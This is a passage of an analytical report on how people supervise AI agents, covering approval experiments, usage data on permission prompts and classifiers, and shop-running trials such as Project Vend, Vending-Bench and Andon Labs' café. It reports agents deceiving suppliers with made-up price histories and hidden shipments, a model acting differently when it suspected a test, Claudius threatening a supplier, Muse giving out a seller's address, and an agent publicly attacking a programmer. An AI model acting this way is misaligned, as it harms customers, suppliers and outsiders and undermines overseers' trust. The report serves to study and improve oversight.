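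In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required tests, but often they only repeated the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work. One defect made a billing program ignore refunds. Rerunning an example without refunds could not have exposed it, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should have been zero. In five other cases, participants produced evidence of the defect but failed to recognise it.

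A visible failure made people more careful, though perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of this effect is very uncertain.

People who review agents that use a web browser have similar difficulties. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to supervise an agent comparing aquarium ticket prices. For six of them, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six noticed, and none of them arrived at the right answer.

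In a later study, 12 other people judged finished runs, half of which had produced wrong answers. An improved interface listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. The published averages imply that participants rejected 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface. But when they wrongly accepted an answer, their confidence rose from 3.6 on a seven-point scale with the old interface to 4.8 with the new one.

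The share of errors that people caught varied widely between the experiments, and one likely reason is how common the errors were.

| Experiment | What people had to catch | How common it was | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A dangerous command | One per session, sometimes after 50 or more prompts | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | A hidden defect in code | 2 of 6 tasks | 39% |
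| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, later study | A wrong answer | Half of all runs | 54% |
| Yan, approving every action | An action beyond the request | 7 of 18 actions | 59.6% |

People did worst where the problems they had to catch were rarest, though the tasks differ too much to prove that rarity was the cause. A reliable agent makes few errors, so its operator's situation is more like that of Anthropic's testers than that of someone who knows half the answers are wrong.

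It is less clear how late people notice errors than how often they notice them. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study had people supervise live runs, but it recorded only whether they noticed errors, not how many steps it took them. People watching live can still miss errors. The aquarium agent also assumed that its users lived outside Washington State, which affected the price. Only two people noticed, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be looking at that moment.

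*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) reports that eight people watching an agent on websites kept switching between its written plan and the live page, and often missed actions because the page changed so quickly. Supervision helped against manipulative web designs in 14 of 16 tasks, mostly because people stopped the agent when it did something unexpected. Stopping the agent protects the user but leaves tasks unfinished.

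People may contribute more by judging whether a result makes sense than by following each step. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments in which a human working with a team of agents detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the subordinate agents' errors. The agents caught many of the other errors, often through code and logs, while the human could tell whether the output was physically plausible.

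### Supervising a low-stakes task

For low-stakes tasks, these experiments support letting software screen individual actions and saving the person's attention for one or two specific checks. Approving every action takes the most effort, and people do it worst when nearly every action is harmless. The operator should state the limits of the task at the start and block anything the agent should never do, rather than have the agent ask for approval, because the person would probably say yes.

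Reviewers often approve work that merely looks right, so the person should still check the work themselves early in the run and just before any irreversible action. Each check should compare the work with something outside the run, such as the hall booking.

No experiment described here tested this combination over weeks of someone's own work. A secretary who approves one correct mailing every Friday may be as careless by the fiftieth as Anthropic's testers were, or may stay alert because the prompt is rare and the mailings go to real members. Occasionally inserting a known mistake, and telling the secretary afterwards whether they caught it, would help settle this. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants fixed 28% of hidden defects before they saw how their first three solutions had done and 51% afterwards, though practice may explain some of the improvement.

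## How much supervision deployed agents receive

Usage records cover months of people's own work, with real files and customers at stake, which the experiments could not. But the records are much less detailed. A log shows that someone clicked "approve" or stopped an agent, but not whether they had read anything first.

The most detailed records come from a February 2026 study by Anthropic, which used two sources. The first was Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow whole sessions, though nearly all the work is programming. The second was a sample of 998,481 tool calls made through Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build agents on its models. These calls come from thousands of customers, but Anthropic can't tell which ones belong to the same agent run. Its researchers couldn't read the underlying data for privacy reasons, so they used Claude to sort and label it.

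### Approving less and interrupting more

A turn in Claude Code lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted over 45 minutes by January 2026, up from under 25 minutes the previous autumn.

People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with about ten sessions. Anthropic thinks that as people gain experience, they shift from approving each action beforehand to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

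The agent also stops of its own accord. On the most complex tasks it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Claude grouped the reasons from 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns, and these were the most common:

| Why people interrupted | Share | Why the agent stopped | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% | To offer a choice of approaches | 35% |
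| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% | To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% |
| They had changed the requirements | 5% | To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only about a third of interruptions gave the agent a correction or a missing fact. If that share also holds for experienced users, they provided one in about 3% of turns. The agent's questions are also limited, because it asks only when it recognises its own uncertainty. The dinner agent didn't ask about "5/6" because it saw only one possible reading.

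### Risk counted one action at a time

Eighty percent of the API calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible.

The 73% is an upper bound on the human involvement visible in the calls. When Anthropic checked Claude's labels, Claude was nearly always right that a call had no human involvement, but it sometimes labelled calls as having involvement when they had none, for example when an agent was analysing a message a person had written. Some customers may review the results later, where Anthropic can't see it, but that would be too late to prevent an irreversible action. Measured involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones.

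The 0.8% describes single actions, while an operator delegates whole runs. If each action has an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the chance that a run of 100 actions contains at least one is

1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 55%

A forty-step run like the club's has a 27% chance of including at least one irreversible action if actions are independent. That assumption is doubtful, because an agent that answers customers may send emails all day while one that edits code may send none. Runs of 100 actions would contain 0.8 irreversible actions on average. If these all fell in a tenth of the runs, 10% of runs would contain at least one. If no run contained more than one, 80% would. The rate per action is the same in both cases, so an operator can learn very little from it about a run.

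The two percentages also can't be combined. About 8,000 calls were irreversible and about 270,000 had no visible human involvement, so the second group could include all of the irreversible calls or none of them. The share of irreversible actions that a person approved beforehand would be more useful.

Claude also rated groups of similar calls for risk and autonomy on scales from 1 to 10. Agents that automatically sent meeting reminders averaged 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk. This task is similar to sending the dinner invitation, and a reminder with the wrong date would belong to the same low-risk group.

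### Prompts, plans and standing permissions

People approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents, according to figures Anthropic published in August 2026.

The 97% covers only the prompts that remained after many people had switched some or all of them off. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips all prompts, and 62% of users had at some point either used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that allowed some shell commands without a prompt. In Anthropic's breakdown, 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed anything run through a program such as Python, which is almost as broad.

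Anthropic thinks such a high approval rate suggests that many people approve requests by reflex. They may well do so, but the rate alone is weak evidence, because an attentive person would also approve 97 requests in 100 if 97 were harmless. The experiment with 1,053 testers is much better evidence of inattention because the researchers knew which commands were dangerous.

Many people probably reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% is not an error rate either. Still, it suggests that people read plans. A plan arrives before the agent has done anything, describes the whole job in a few lines and takes one sentence to correct. If the dinner agent had proposed "invitation for 6 May, to all 300 members", the secretary would have had something specific to disagree with at step 4. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of software developers, likewise recommends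 that agents confirm the goal and scope before starting instead of only asking about individual actions.

Most of the developers in that study found supervising agents demanding even when their workload had decreased. The paper's hypothesis, still untested, is that demanding supervision leads people to approve code they don't fully understand. Such approvals look the same as careful ones in a usage log.

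### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared harm under manual approval with harm under its classifier. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database. Harm that scored 7 or higher and that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier.

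The classifier was still optional in those months, so users chose their mode rather than being randomly assigned to one. Those who chose the classifier may have had more experience, written clearer instructions or worked on less dangerous systems. Those who kept manual approval may have done so because their work was risky. Any of these differences could produce a gap even if the classifier had no effect.

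The flagging creates a second problem because the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, of which 63 caused serious harm. If the pipeline flagged those 63 and 937 others under manual approval, the share would be 6.3%. If it flagged those 63 and 2,562 others under the classifier, perhaps because it reacted to dangerous commands that the classifier then blocked, the share would be 2.4%, even though the harm was identical. Flagging could equally bias the comparison in the other direction and hide a larger benefit from the classifier.

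A fair test would assign sessions at random and count harm in all of them. It should include sessions with neither prompts nor the classifier, since a quarter of sessions began without prompts. The tester experiment provides some independent evidence that the classifier blocks more than people do, but the ratio of 6.3 to 2.4 is not a reliable estimate of the size of the classifier's effect.

### Figures from other companies

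OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands without asking. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Codex took 9,280 of them within the sandbox. The other 720 would have interrupted a user under manual approval, but an automated reviewer judged them instead, approving 713 and denying 7. Codex found a safer route after four of the denials, and the other three reached a person.

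Careful review and reflexive clicking can produce almost the same approval rate. OpenAI's reviewer approved 99% of the requests it saw, more than Claude Code's users did, but it stopped 90.3% of overreaching actions in tests with artificial cases. Trębacz and colleagues, like Anthropic, found that people habitually grant broad permissions. A sizeable minority of OpenAI's own staff let Codex run any command beginning with "python".

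Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, has a similar classifier. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that it blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of chats interrupt the user at least once. The companies' numbers can't be used to rank their products, because each company sends different actions to its reviewer, and one counts actions while another counts chats. But they all show that people now decide on very few of a coding agent's actions.

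Records from outside Anthropic also link long runs with little human involvement. *AI Agent Autonomy*, by jellyfishresearch, used Claude Code data from other companies and classed a turn as having low supervision if a person was active for at most 30% of it. Supervision was low in 9% of the shorter turns (the bottom nine-tenths by length) and 83% of the longest 0.1%. Part of the difference arises because a turn runs from one human input to the next, so one minute of typing is half of a two-minute turn but about 1% of a 90-minute one. The measure also excludes time spent watching without typing.

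Long turns with low supervision added about 11,800 lines of code on average, roughly eleven times as many as long turns with high supervision, which leaves a lot to review afterwards. Some turns are long only because the agent is waiting, though. One agent in this collection ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automatic build to finish.

### Whether experienced users supervise better

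Anthropic bases its view that experienced users still actively monitor agents on a rise in interruptions from 5% to about 9% of turns. It says the rise could also reflect experienced users taking on harder tasks, which need more human input, or Claude Code's default settings at the time, which started everyone on manual approval.

People who switch prompts off can no longer reject them. If users reject 3% of prompts, a turn with four prompts has an 11% chance of at least one rejection. Without those rejections, experienced users might intervene less in total, even with four extra interruptions per hundred turns.

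If experienced users' turns are more than 1.8 times as long as beginners', they interrupt less often per minute of the agent's work than beginners do. The averages also don't show which sessions the interruptions happened in. They would be the same if experienced users interrupted only in sessions where they still approved some actions and ignored the agent in the rest.

Experienced users may also differ from beginners in ways other than experience. The study included only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by its publication had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have interrupted it often from the first week. Following the same users over time would separate the effect of experience from differences between users.

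Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude Code's success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled. Anthropic sees both this fall and the rise in interventions among experienced customers as good signs. Both interpretations may be right, but if so, the number of interventions can't by itself measure the quality of supervision.

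Above all, the counts leave out timing. An interruption at step 5 of the dinner run would save the invitation and one at step 41 would not, but both count the same. To find out whether people intervene in time, researchers would have to sample sessions and mark when each error began, when the user stepped in, and when the error first had an irreversible effect. They could then calculate the share of all errors, including unnoticed ones, that users stopped before the correction window closed. Comparing that share between beginners and experienced users on similar tasks would test the claim directly. Claude Code's records contain the necessary sequence of events, but the API sample does not.

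Even a timely interruption may be unnecessary if the agent was about to correct itself. Researchers could check this by resuming some runs without the interruption, as Ji and colleagues did when they tested Sentry.

Anthropic advises policymakers to ask whether people can monitor agents and intervene effectively, rather than require approval of every action. The poor results of manual approval support the advice against requiring it. Interruption rates show that people sometimes intervene, but not that they would do so in time when it mattered.

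### What consumer agents do without asking

Companies publish rules for supervising personal agents but hardly any figures on how often supervision happens. A dot, OpenAI's personal agent, has its own computer and keeps working between conversations. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, users choose what it can do on its own and can pause it at any time. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) adds that users can set custom rules and that a separate check takes place before a dot acts. Yan's experiment suggested that custom rules may protect people less than they expect.

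Purchases receive the closest supervision. When a dot buys something through ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched for some US subscribers in November 2026, the user reviews the items, total and card, then confirms with a check such as a face or fingerprint scan. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects users to eventually hand over purchases entirely, within limits on spending, categories or periods. Meta's personal agent, Muse, can keep comparing products after the user closes the app. But it needs separate approval for each purchase, even if the user has connected the shop and saved a payment method (GeekRadar, *Meta launches Muse in the UK*, 2026).

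Other permissions last longer. According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), a ChatGPT dot asks before it signs in to a website with a saved login, then stays signed in until the session expires. The user approves the login but not each action the dot then takes on the site, although other checks may still apply.

OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists settings for connected apps that range from asking every time to allowing everything. A middle setting approves low-risk actions automatically, while higher-risk ones may need confirmation or be refused. The document gives sending an invitation as an example of an action that may need additional review, so this setting would probably hold the club's mailing until the secretary consents.

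OpenAI is stricter by default with workplace agents. According to its *Workspace agents security overview*, a person must approve any action that can change something, unless the agent's author configures it differently. An earlier OpenAI agent, Operator, was also supposed to ask before any significant action, such as placing an order or sending an email, according to *Introducing Operator*.

A case from September 2026 shows how much a standing permission can cover. Matt Robb, a seller in Toronto, was using Muse to sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Sood (2026) reports in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that Muse negotiated with a buyer, agreed on a price, gave out Robb's address and arranged a pickup. Robb was away and didn't know a buyer was coming. The buyer waited about 20 minutes and left without the keyboard.

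Meta began an investigation, and at first it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions. Robb later said that a standing setting for Marketplace messages had allowed the replies, according to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), but he had expected Muse to ask again before a visit. One case cannot show how often this happens, but it suggests that the approval rules depend more on whether an action spends money than on whether it can be undone. Muse must ask before any purchase, even though the buyer can often return it, but under a setting for replies it gave a stranger a home address, which cannot be undone.

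## Trials that leave agents to run a shop or a project

Trials that put an agent in charge of a small business give more detail than usage records, because the people running them read the agent's messages and publish the ones that show mistakes. The best known is Project Vend, in which Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, let an agent run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025. The stakes seemed low because the customers were colleagues who mostly bought snacks.

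### The first month of Project Vend

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first month of a shop run by Claudius, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 3.7. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and dealt with customers on Slack, the office messaging service. Andon Labs' staff filled the shelves and also acted as the wholesaler, without telling the agent. The email tool could not send real emails, so Claudius could not use it to contact strangers.

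The shop lost money through a series of small decisions. An employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted one too, and Claudius quoted prices without finding out what the cubes cost. It then bought many cubes to resell for less than it had paid, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. Customers also talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods. It passed up an offer of $100 for six cans of a soft drink that sells online for $15.

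Staff corrections did not last. One employee asked why the shop gave employees 25% off when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. The employee's objection was correct and clear, but nothing carried the correction over into later conversations.

On the afternoon of 31 March, Claudius described a conversation with "Sarah," a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have signed a contract in person at the Simpsons' home address. The next morning it promised to deliver goods wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected, it tried to email Anthropic's security team many times. It returned to normal after writing a note about an imaginary meeting at which security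 had explained everything as an April Fool's joke.

People noticed this error on the first afternoon, but it lasted into the next day, and Claudius recovered by adopting a second false belief. Anthropic doesn't know what started the episode or why it ended. There was little to undo because Claudius couldn't deliver anything or send real email.

### Better tools and a second agent

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which the shop was more successful. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It could see what it had paid for each item, keep customer records, compare suppliers in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. It still could not pay for anything itself and had to go through a person for every purchase. Loss-making weeks became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London.

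One of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering a request for a new product. It then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but they were more realistic. Unlike the employee's advice about discounts, this requirement applied to every such request.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash approved about eight requests for leniency for each one it refused. Anthropic thinks the shop may have made money in spite of its manager, which ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots.

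In one case of these shared blind spots, neither Claudius nor Cash saw a problem with an illegal onion contract. An engineer asked Claudius to agree in advance on a January price for a large quantity of onions. Cash proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with one side paying the other the difference if the market price moved. Cash cancelled the plan after another member of staff told them that the Onion Futures Act, a US law from 1958, bans this kind of contract.

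The correction came before the agents had obtained exact quotes, so there was nothing to reverse. But it depended on a colleague who happened to know about an obscure law. A spending limit would probably not have helped, since the onions were worth only $260. A rule that a person must approve every contract would at least have made someone look at this one.

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines that agents ran in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. Staff read almost every customer conversation. Other AI models watched short stretches of the agents' remaining output as it appeared, and a further model went through the logs later. None of the agents made a meaningful profit, even though staff intervened regularly. The two companies' reports describe several other errors that people stopped:

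| What the agent did | What led to it | Who stopped it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed to resell MacBooks for $5 each | Someone copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile | The person who had to place the order | Nobody ordered any |
| Wrote to MIT about licensing algorithms | A customer pretended to have $1 million to spend | A person who reviewed the email | The email never went out |
| Offered a colleague $10 an hour to guard the shop | A report of shoplifting | Another colleague | The agent backed down |
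| Announced that an employee was the new CEO | A muddled vote on the manager's name | The people running the project | They gave the job to Cash |

Requiring approval before the agent acted stopped the first two errors, and would have done so even if nobody had followed the conversation. The other two corrections depended on someone noticing the error. Four anecdotes aren't enough to establish which form of supervision catches more errors, particularly because the companies chose which anecdotes to publish.

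The agents' dependence on people also caused problems. Andon Labs' staff handled refunds by hand, and once, when they had not responded for about half an hour, the manager agent was filling its notes with capital letters about a "nuclear payment apocalypse". An operator who makes an agent wait for a person has to make sure that someone is available to respond.

### From a special offer to cancelled orders

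The same report contains an error chain that runs from a bad idea to its correction. The agent was built on Claude Sonnet 4.

1. The agent launched a "Happy Hour" in which everything cost $1, including special orders. One customer asked for a Tesla Cybertruck, and the agent added it to his bill for $1.
2. Another customer saw nothing he wanted and asked to buy credit for later. The agent offered him $50 of credit for $1.
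3. A third customer asked for 1,000 of these credits for $1,000. The agent first took this to mean $1,000 of credit, which would have cost the shop nothing. He told it to do the sum again, and it agreed to $50,000.
4. The agent let him pay the $1,000 out of his new credit. After another $13 of orders, he had $48,987 left to spend.
5. Someone asked the agent whether the Happy Hour was financially viable. It worked out that the goods would cost about $493,345, against revenue of $40, and asked Andon Labs for guidance.
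6. The agent cancelled orders from the Happy Hour.

(Andon Labs presents the Cybertruck and the credits as separate examples, so the truck may have come after the credits.)

At step 3, the agent's misunderstanding protected the shop until a customer with something to gain "corrected" it. The useful intervention was a question at step 5, which prompted the agent to do a calculation it could have done before launching the offer. Even then, the agent's message to Andon Labs counted the $1,000 as a "major cash injection", although the customer had apparently paid it out of his own credit.

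Andon Labs gives no times for these messages, so nobody can tell how long the error lasted. The orders were probably easy to cancel because the agent could not buy the goods itself. With a working company card, it might have bought them between steps 1 and 5, leaving no chance to correct the error.

### The simulated shop

Before Project Vend, Andon Labs tested models on a simulated vending machine. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave nine models $500 each and charged them $2 a day. Other software played the suppliers and customers. Each run lasted up to 2,000 messages, and nobody intervened. If the model stopped using its tools, the program sent a standard message telling it to continue.

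Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with $2,218 on average, compared with $844 for a person who tried the task once. But every model had runs that went wrong, and these rarely recovered. The trouble usually started when the agent tried to stock the machine on the morning of the delivery date in a supplier's email, before the goods arrived later that day. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem. In its worst run, Sonnet instead declared the business closed, then reported the $2 daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime.

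One run by Gemini 2.0 Flash did recover, but slowly. At message 245, the model wrote that its business had failed. Around message 1,081, it inferred from the date on an email that its goods had arrived after it tried to stock them. A supervisor could probably have saved more than 800 messages by telling it to check the inventory again. The standard message to continue lacked such specific guidance, as did the unexplained warnings that failed to help agents in the interruption experiments.

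The current version, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, is harder. It runs for a full simulated year, adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and refund requests, and scores only the final bank balance. On the leaderboard in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, GPT-6 Astra leads with an average of $15,515, give or take $1,074, and Claude Opus 5 is second with $11,182. Astra's margin would have been several times larger if even one of its five runs had ended with nothing, so the best model probably no longer derails in the way the 2025 models did. Its average is still far below the $63,000 that Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy could earn.

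Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Sol earned $14,428, more than any model except Astra, so an operator who checked only its bank balance would have missed the deception. *AutoVend* (2026), which describes another vending simulation, notes more generally that final outcomes reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed.

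Opus 5 behaved similarly when it competed against other models. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), it paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over six runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. The models could email a "management" address, but every email got the same automatic reply and nobody acted on any of them. The test therefore shows how Opus 5 behaved when managers never intervened, and it might behave differently if they answered.

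Another weakness of simulations is that a model may recognise them. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 suspected a test and recalled details from the original paper. The model treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions, placed only small orders, and came twelfth. Its score may reflect how it behaves in an exam more than how it would run a shop.

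### A store, a café and fifteen small businesses

In its 2026 trials, Andon Labs used real premises and real employees. In San Francisco, the company gave Luna, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a three-year lease, $100,000 and a company card, and told the agent to open a shop and make a profit. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna chose the stock, set the hours and hired the staff. The shop had not made a profit by August.

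Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it. One worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts. For months Luna issued warnings and arranged training but took no action under the contract. Andon Labs eventually told it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still suitable. Luna recommended dismissal, which people at the company reviewed and carried out. Andon Labs formally employs all the shop's workers so that nobody's livelihood depends on the agent's judgement alone.

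In this case, waiting showed that Luna would not find the policy by itself for months. The lab also kept the decision reversible until a person had considered it. But a reader who saw only the headline about an AI firing a worker would misunderstand what the agent had done alone.

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026, run by Mona, an agent built on Google's Gemini. Mona found the staff and obtained the permits, while people made the coffee. *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (PYMNTS) reports revenue of over $4,000 in the first fourteen days. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that by 12 May the café had sales of $5,700 but had spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. Some of that spending was on setup. By November the café was selling fewer than ten items on most days, and the fees for running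 the model often matched or exceeded the day's revenue, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026).

Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and 120 eggs for a café that had no stove. When the baristas said they couldn't cook the eggs, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they replied that the eggs would probably explode. Andon Labs suspects that Mona forgets old orders once they no longer fit into the text the model can take in at once. That may well explain the repeated orders, though in the original Vending-Bench the breakdowns did not coincide with the models' memory filling up.

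The baristas caught the egg problem in time, but the experiment also caused them problems. One told AFP that Mona messaged him at all hours of the night, forgot his holiday requests and regularly asked him to pay for purchases himself, according to Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* Andon Labs said it would have stepped in if Mona had offered poor wages, but it evidently did not consider the late-night messages reason enough to intervene.

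Outsiders had even less say. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of Mona sending suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to change or cancel mistaken orders. Even when an order can be cancelled, the supplier has still lost time. Mona also sent the police a sketch of the outdoor seating without ever having seen the street, and the police returned it for revision.

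Willison compares the café with AI Village, a public experiment whose AI agents angered the programmer Rob Pike in December 2025 by sending him unsolicited thank-you emails as an "act of kindness". Willison considers the café worse because the suppliers and the police had to do actual work. He argues that in such experiments a person should check any outgoing action that affects other people. In Project Vend, such a check stopped the email to MIT.

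*AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in Andon Labs' newest trial, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece and no human help. Rules set beforehand required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours, and banned unsolicited approaches to potential customers. All fifteen businesses lost money. Astra did best, losing an average of $89 per business, but it sold nothing. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* reports that one business, a same-day printing service for funeral programmes, made two sales and lost $503.

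Seventy-seven hours is very little time for a new business to find customers, so the losses are weak evidence that the agents ran their businesses badly. The trial is more useful as a model of supervision, since a ban on unsolicited messages protects strangers without anyone having to interrupt the agent.

Other trials have involved more human help than their descriptions suggest. People stocked Anthropic's original vending machine and approved its purchases, although Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes its premise as a business that an agent runs "with no human input". Anthropic says that even in the second phase the agents needed "a great deal of human support", partly to get them out of trouble with customers.

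### Whether intervening spoils the test

The argument for leaving an agent alone in order to learn from it goes roughly as follows:

1. The purpose of the trial is to find out what the agent does without help.
2. An intervention that works changes what the agent does next.
3. What the agent does after an intervention is therefore poor evidence of what it would have done alone.
4. So the operator should not intervene.

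The first premise is true of many trials, though Andon Labs says it also wants to expose safety problems before they cause widespread harm. The second is true almost by definition. The third is also true, but only of what happens after the intervention. What the agent did before then, including the decision that made someone step in, is still evidence of how it behaves unassisted. When a reviewer held back the email to MIT, Andon Labs already knew that the agent would have sent it. It only missed seeing MIT's reply and what the agent would have done with it.

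The argument against intervening holds only if the rest of the run is worth more than the harm the operator could prevent. That may be true when the harm is a fridge full of overpriced cubes, but it is much harder to defend when the harm falls on someone who never agreed to take part, as in the MJ Rathbun incident. Even when operators have good reason not to intervene, they can still watch, because reading the log does not disturb the run.

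Operators tend to step in when things look worst, so their interventions remove the worst failures from the results. If ten agents each run a shop for 30 days and the operators rescue three of them from bankruptcy without disclosing it, a report that all ten survived would be badly misleading.

The operators can avoid this by logging everything, deciding before the start what will make them stop a run, and recording every intervention. They could then report that seven of the ten shops lasted 30 days without help, and say when and why the other three needed it. Those three should count as failures of unassisted operation at the point when the operators stepped in, because leaving them out would make the result seven out of seven.

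Project Vend met the first condition fairly well, since Andon Labs kept logs and read most conversations. Reading them did not stop the agents from making major mistakes. A model might behave differently if it suspects it is being tested, as Fable 5.2 did, but it can suspect this whether or not anyone reads the logs.

The project only partly satisfied the second condition. The rule that a person must place every purchase was fixed and easy to interpret, because the agents made the decisions while people controlled the money. Other interventions were improvised. If the colleague who knew about onion futures had been away, the same agents might have signed an illegal contract, and the trial would have produced a different result for reasons unrelated to them.

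The published accounts fall short on the third condition. They describe memorable interventions but omit the total number. "Regular intervention" could mean once a day or once a month, so readers can't calculate how long the agents usually ran before they needed help.

The improvement in the second phase is hard to explain mainly because Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions and added a manager, while its employees were growing tired of haggling. The phases also overlapped. Any of these changes could have produced some of the profit. Rescues were a smaller problem, since stopping the onion contract, for example, lost the trial almost no information. Both agents had already shown that they would accept it.

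Even a complete record of one shop would leave it uncertain how often agents make errors. Project Vend shows that an agent can agree to an illegal contract, but not whether one agent in three or one in a thousand would do so. The fifteen new businesses provide slightly more information, because all of them lost money over 77 hours. If each had the same independent chance of doing so, the lower bound on that chance would be about 82% at the 95% confidence level. But the businesses shared three models, one platform and one week, so they were not really independent.

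A single shop also cannot show what closer supervision would have changed, because nobody can run the same month again with a more attentive operator. A simulation can be rerun, so Andon Labs could have a person answer the management emails in half of its Vending-Bench runs and leave the automatic reply in the other half. Comparing the refunds, the lies to suppliers and the final balances would show how much it helps to have a manager who answers.

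## The MJ Rathbun agent and its nearly absent operator

The operator of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked a volunteer programmer by name in February 2026, had arranged to hear from it as little as possible. By contrast, the people running Andon Labs' vending machines read most of their agents' conversations and held back at least one email to an outsider. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh (2026), the programmer MJ Rathbun attacked, describes what happened in four blog posts, the last of which includes parts of an anonymous statement by the operator.

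### From a code request to a public attack

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, a free Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. He had found a way to make it slightly faster and wrote the idea up as an exercise for newcomers, though changing the code himself would have taken less time. Matplotlib requires any new code to have a human in the loop who can show that they understand it.

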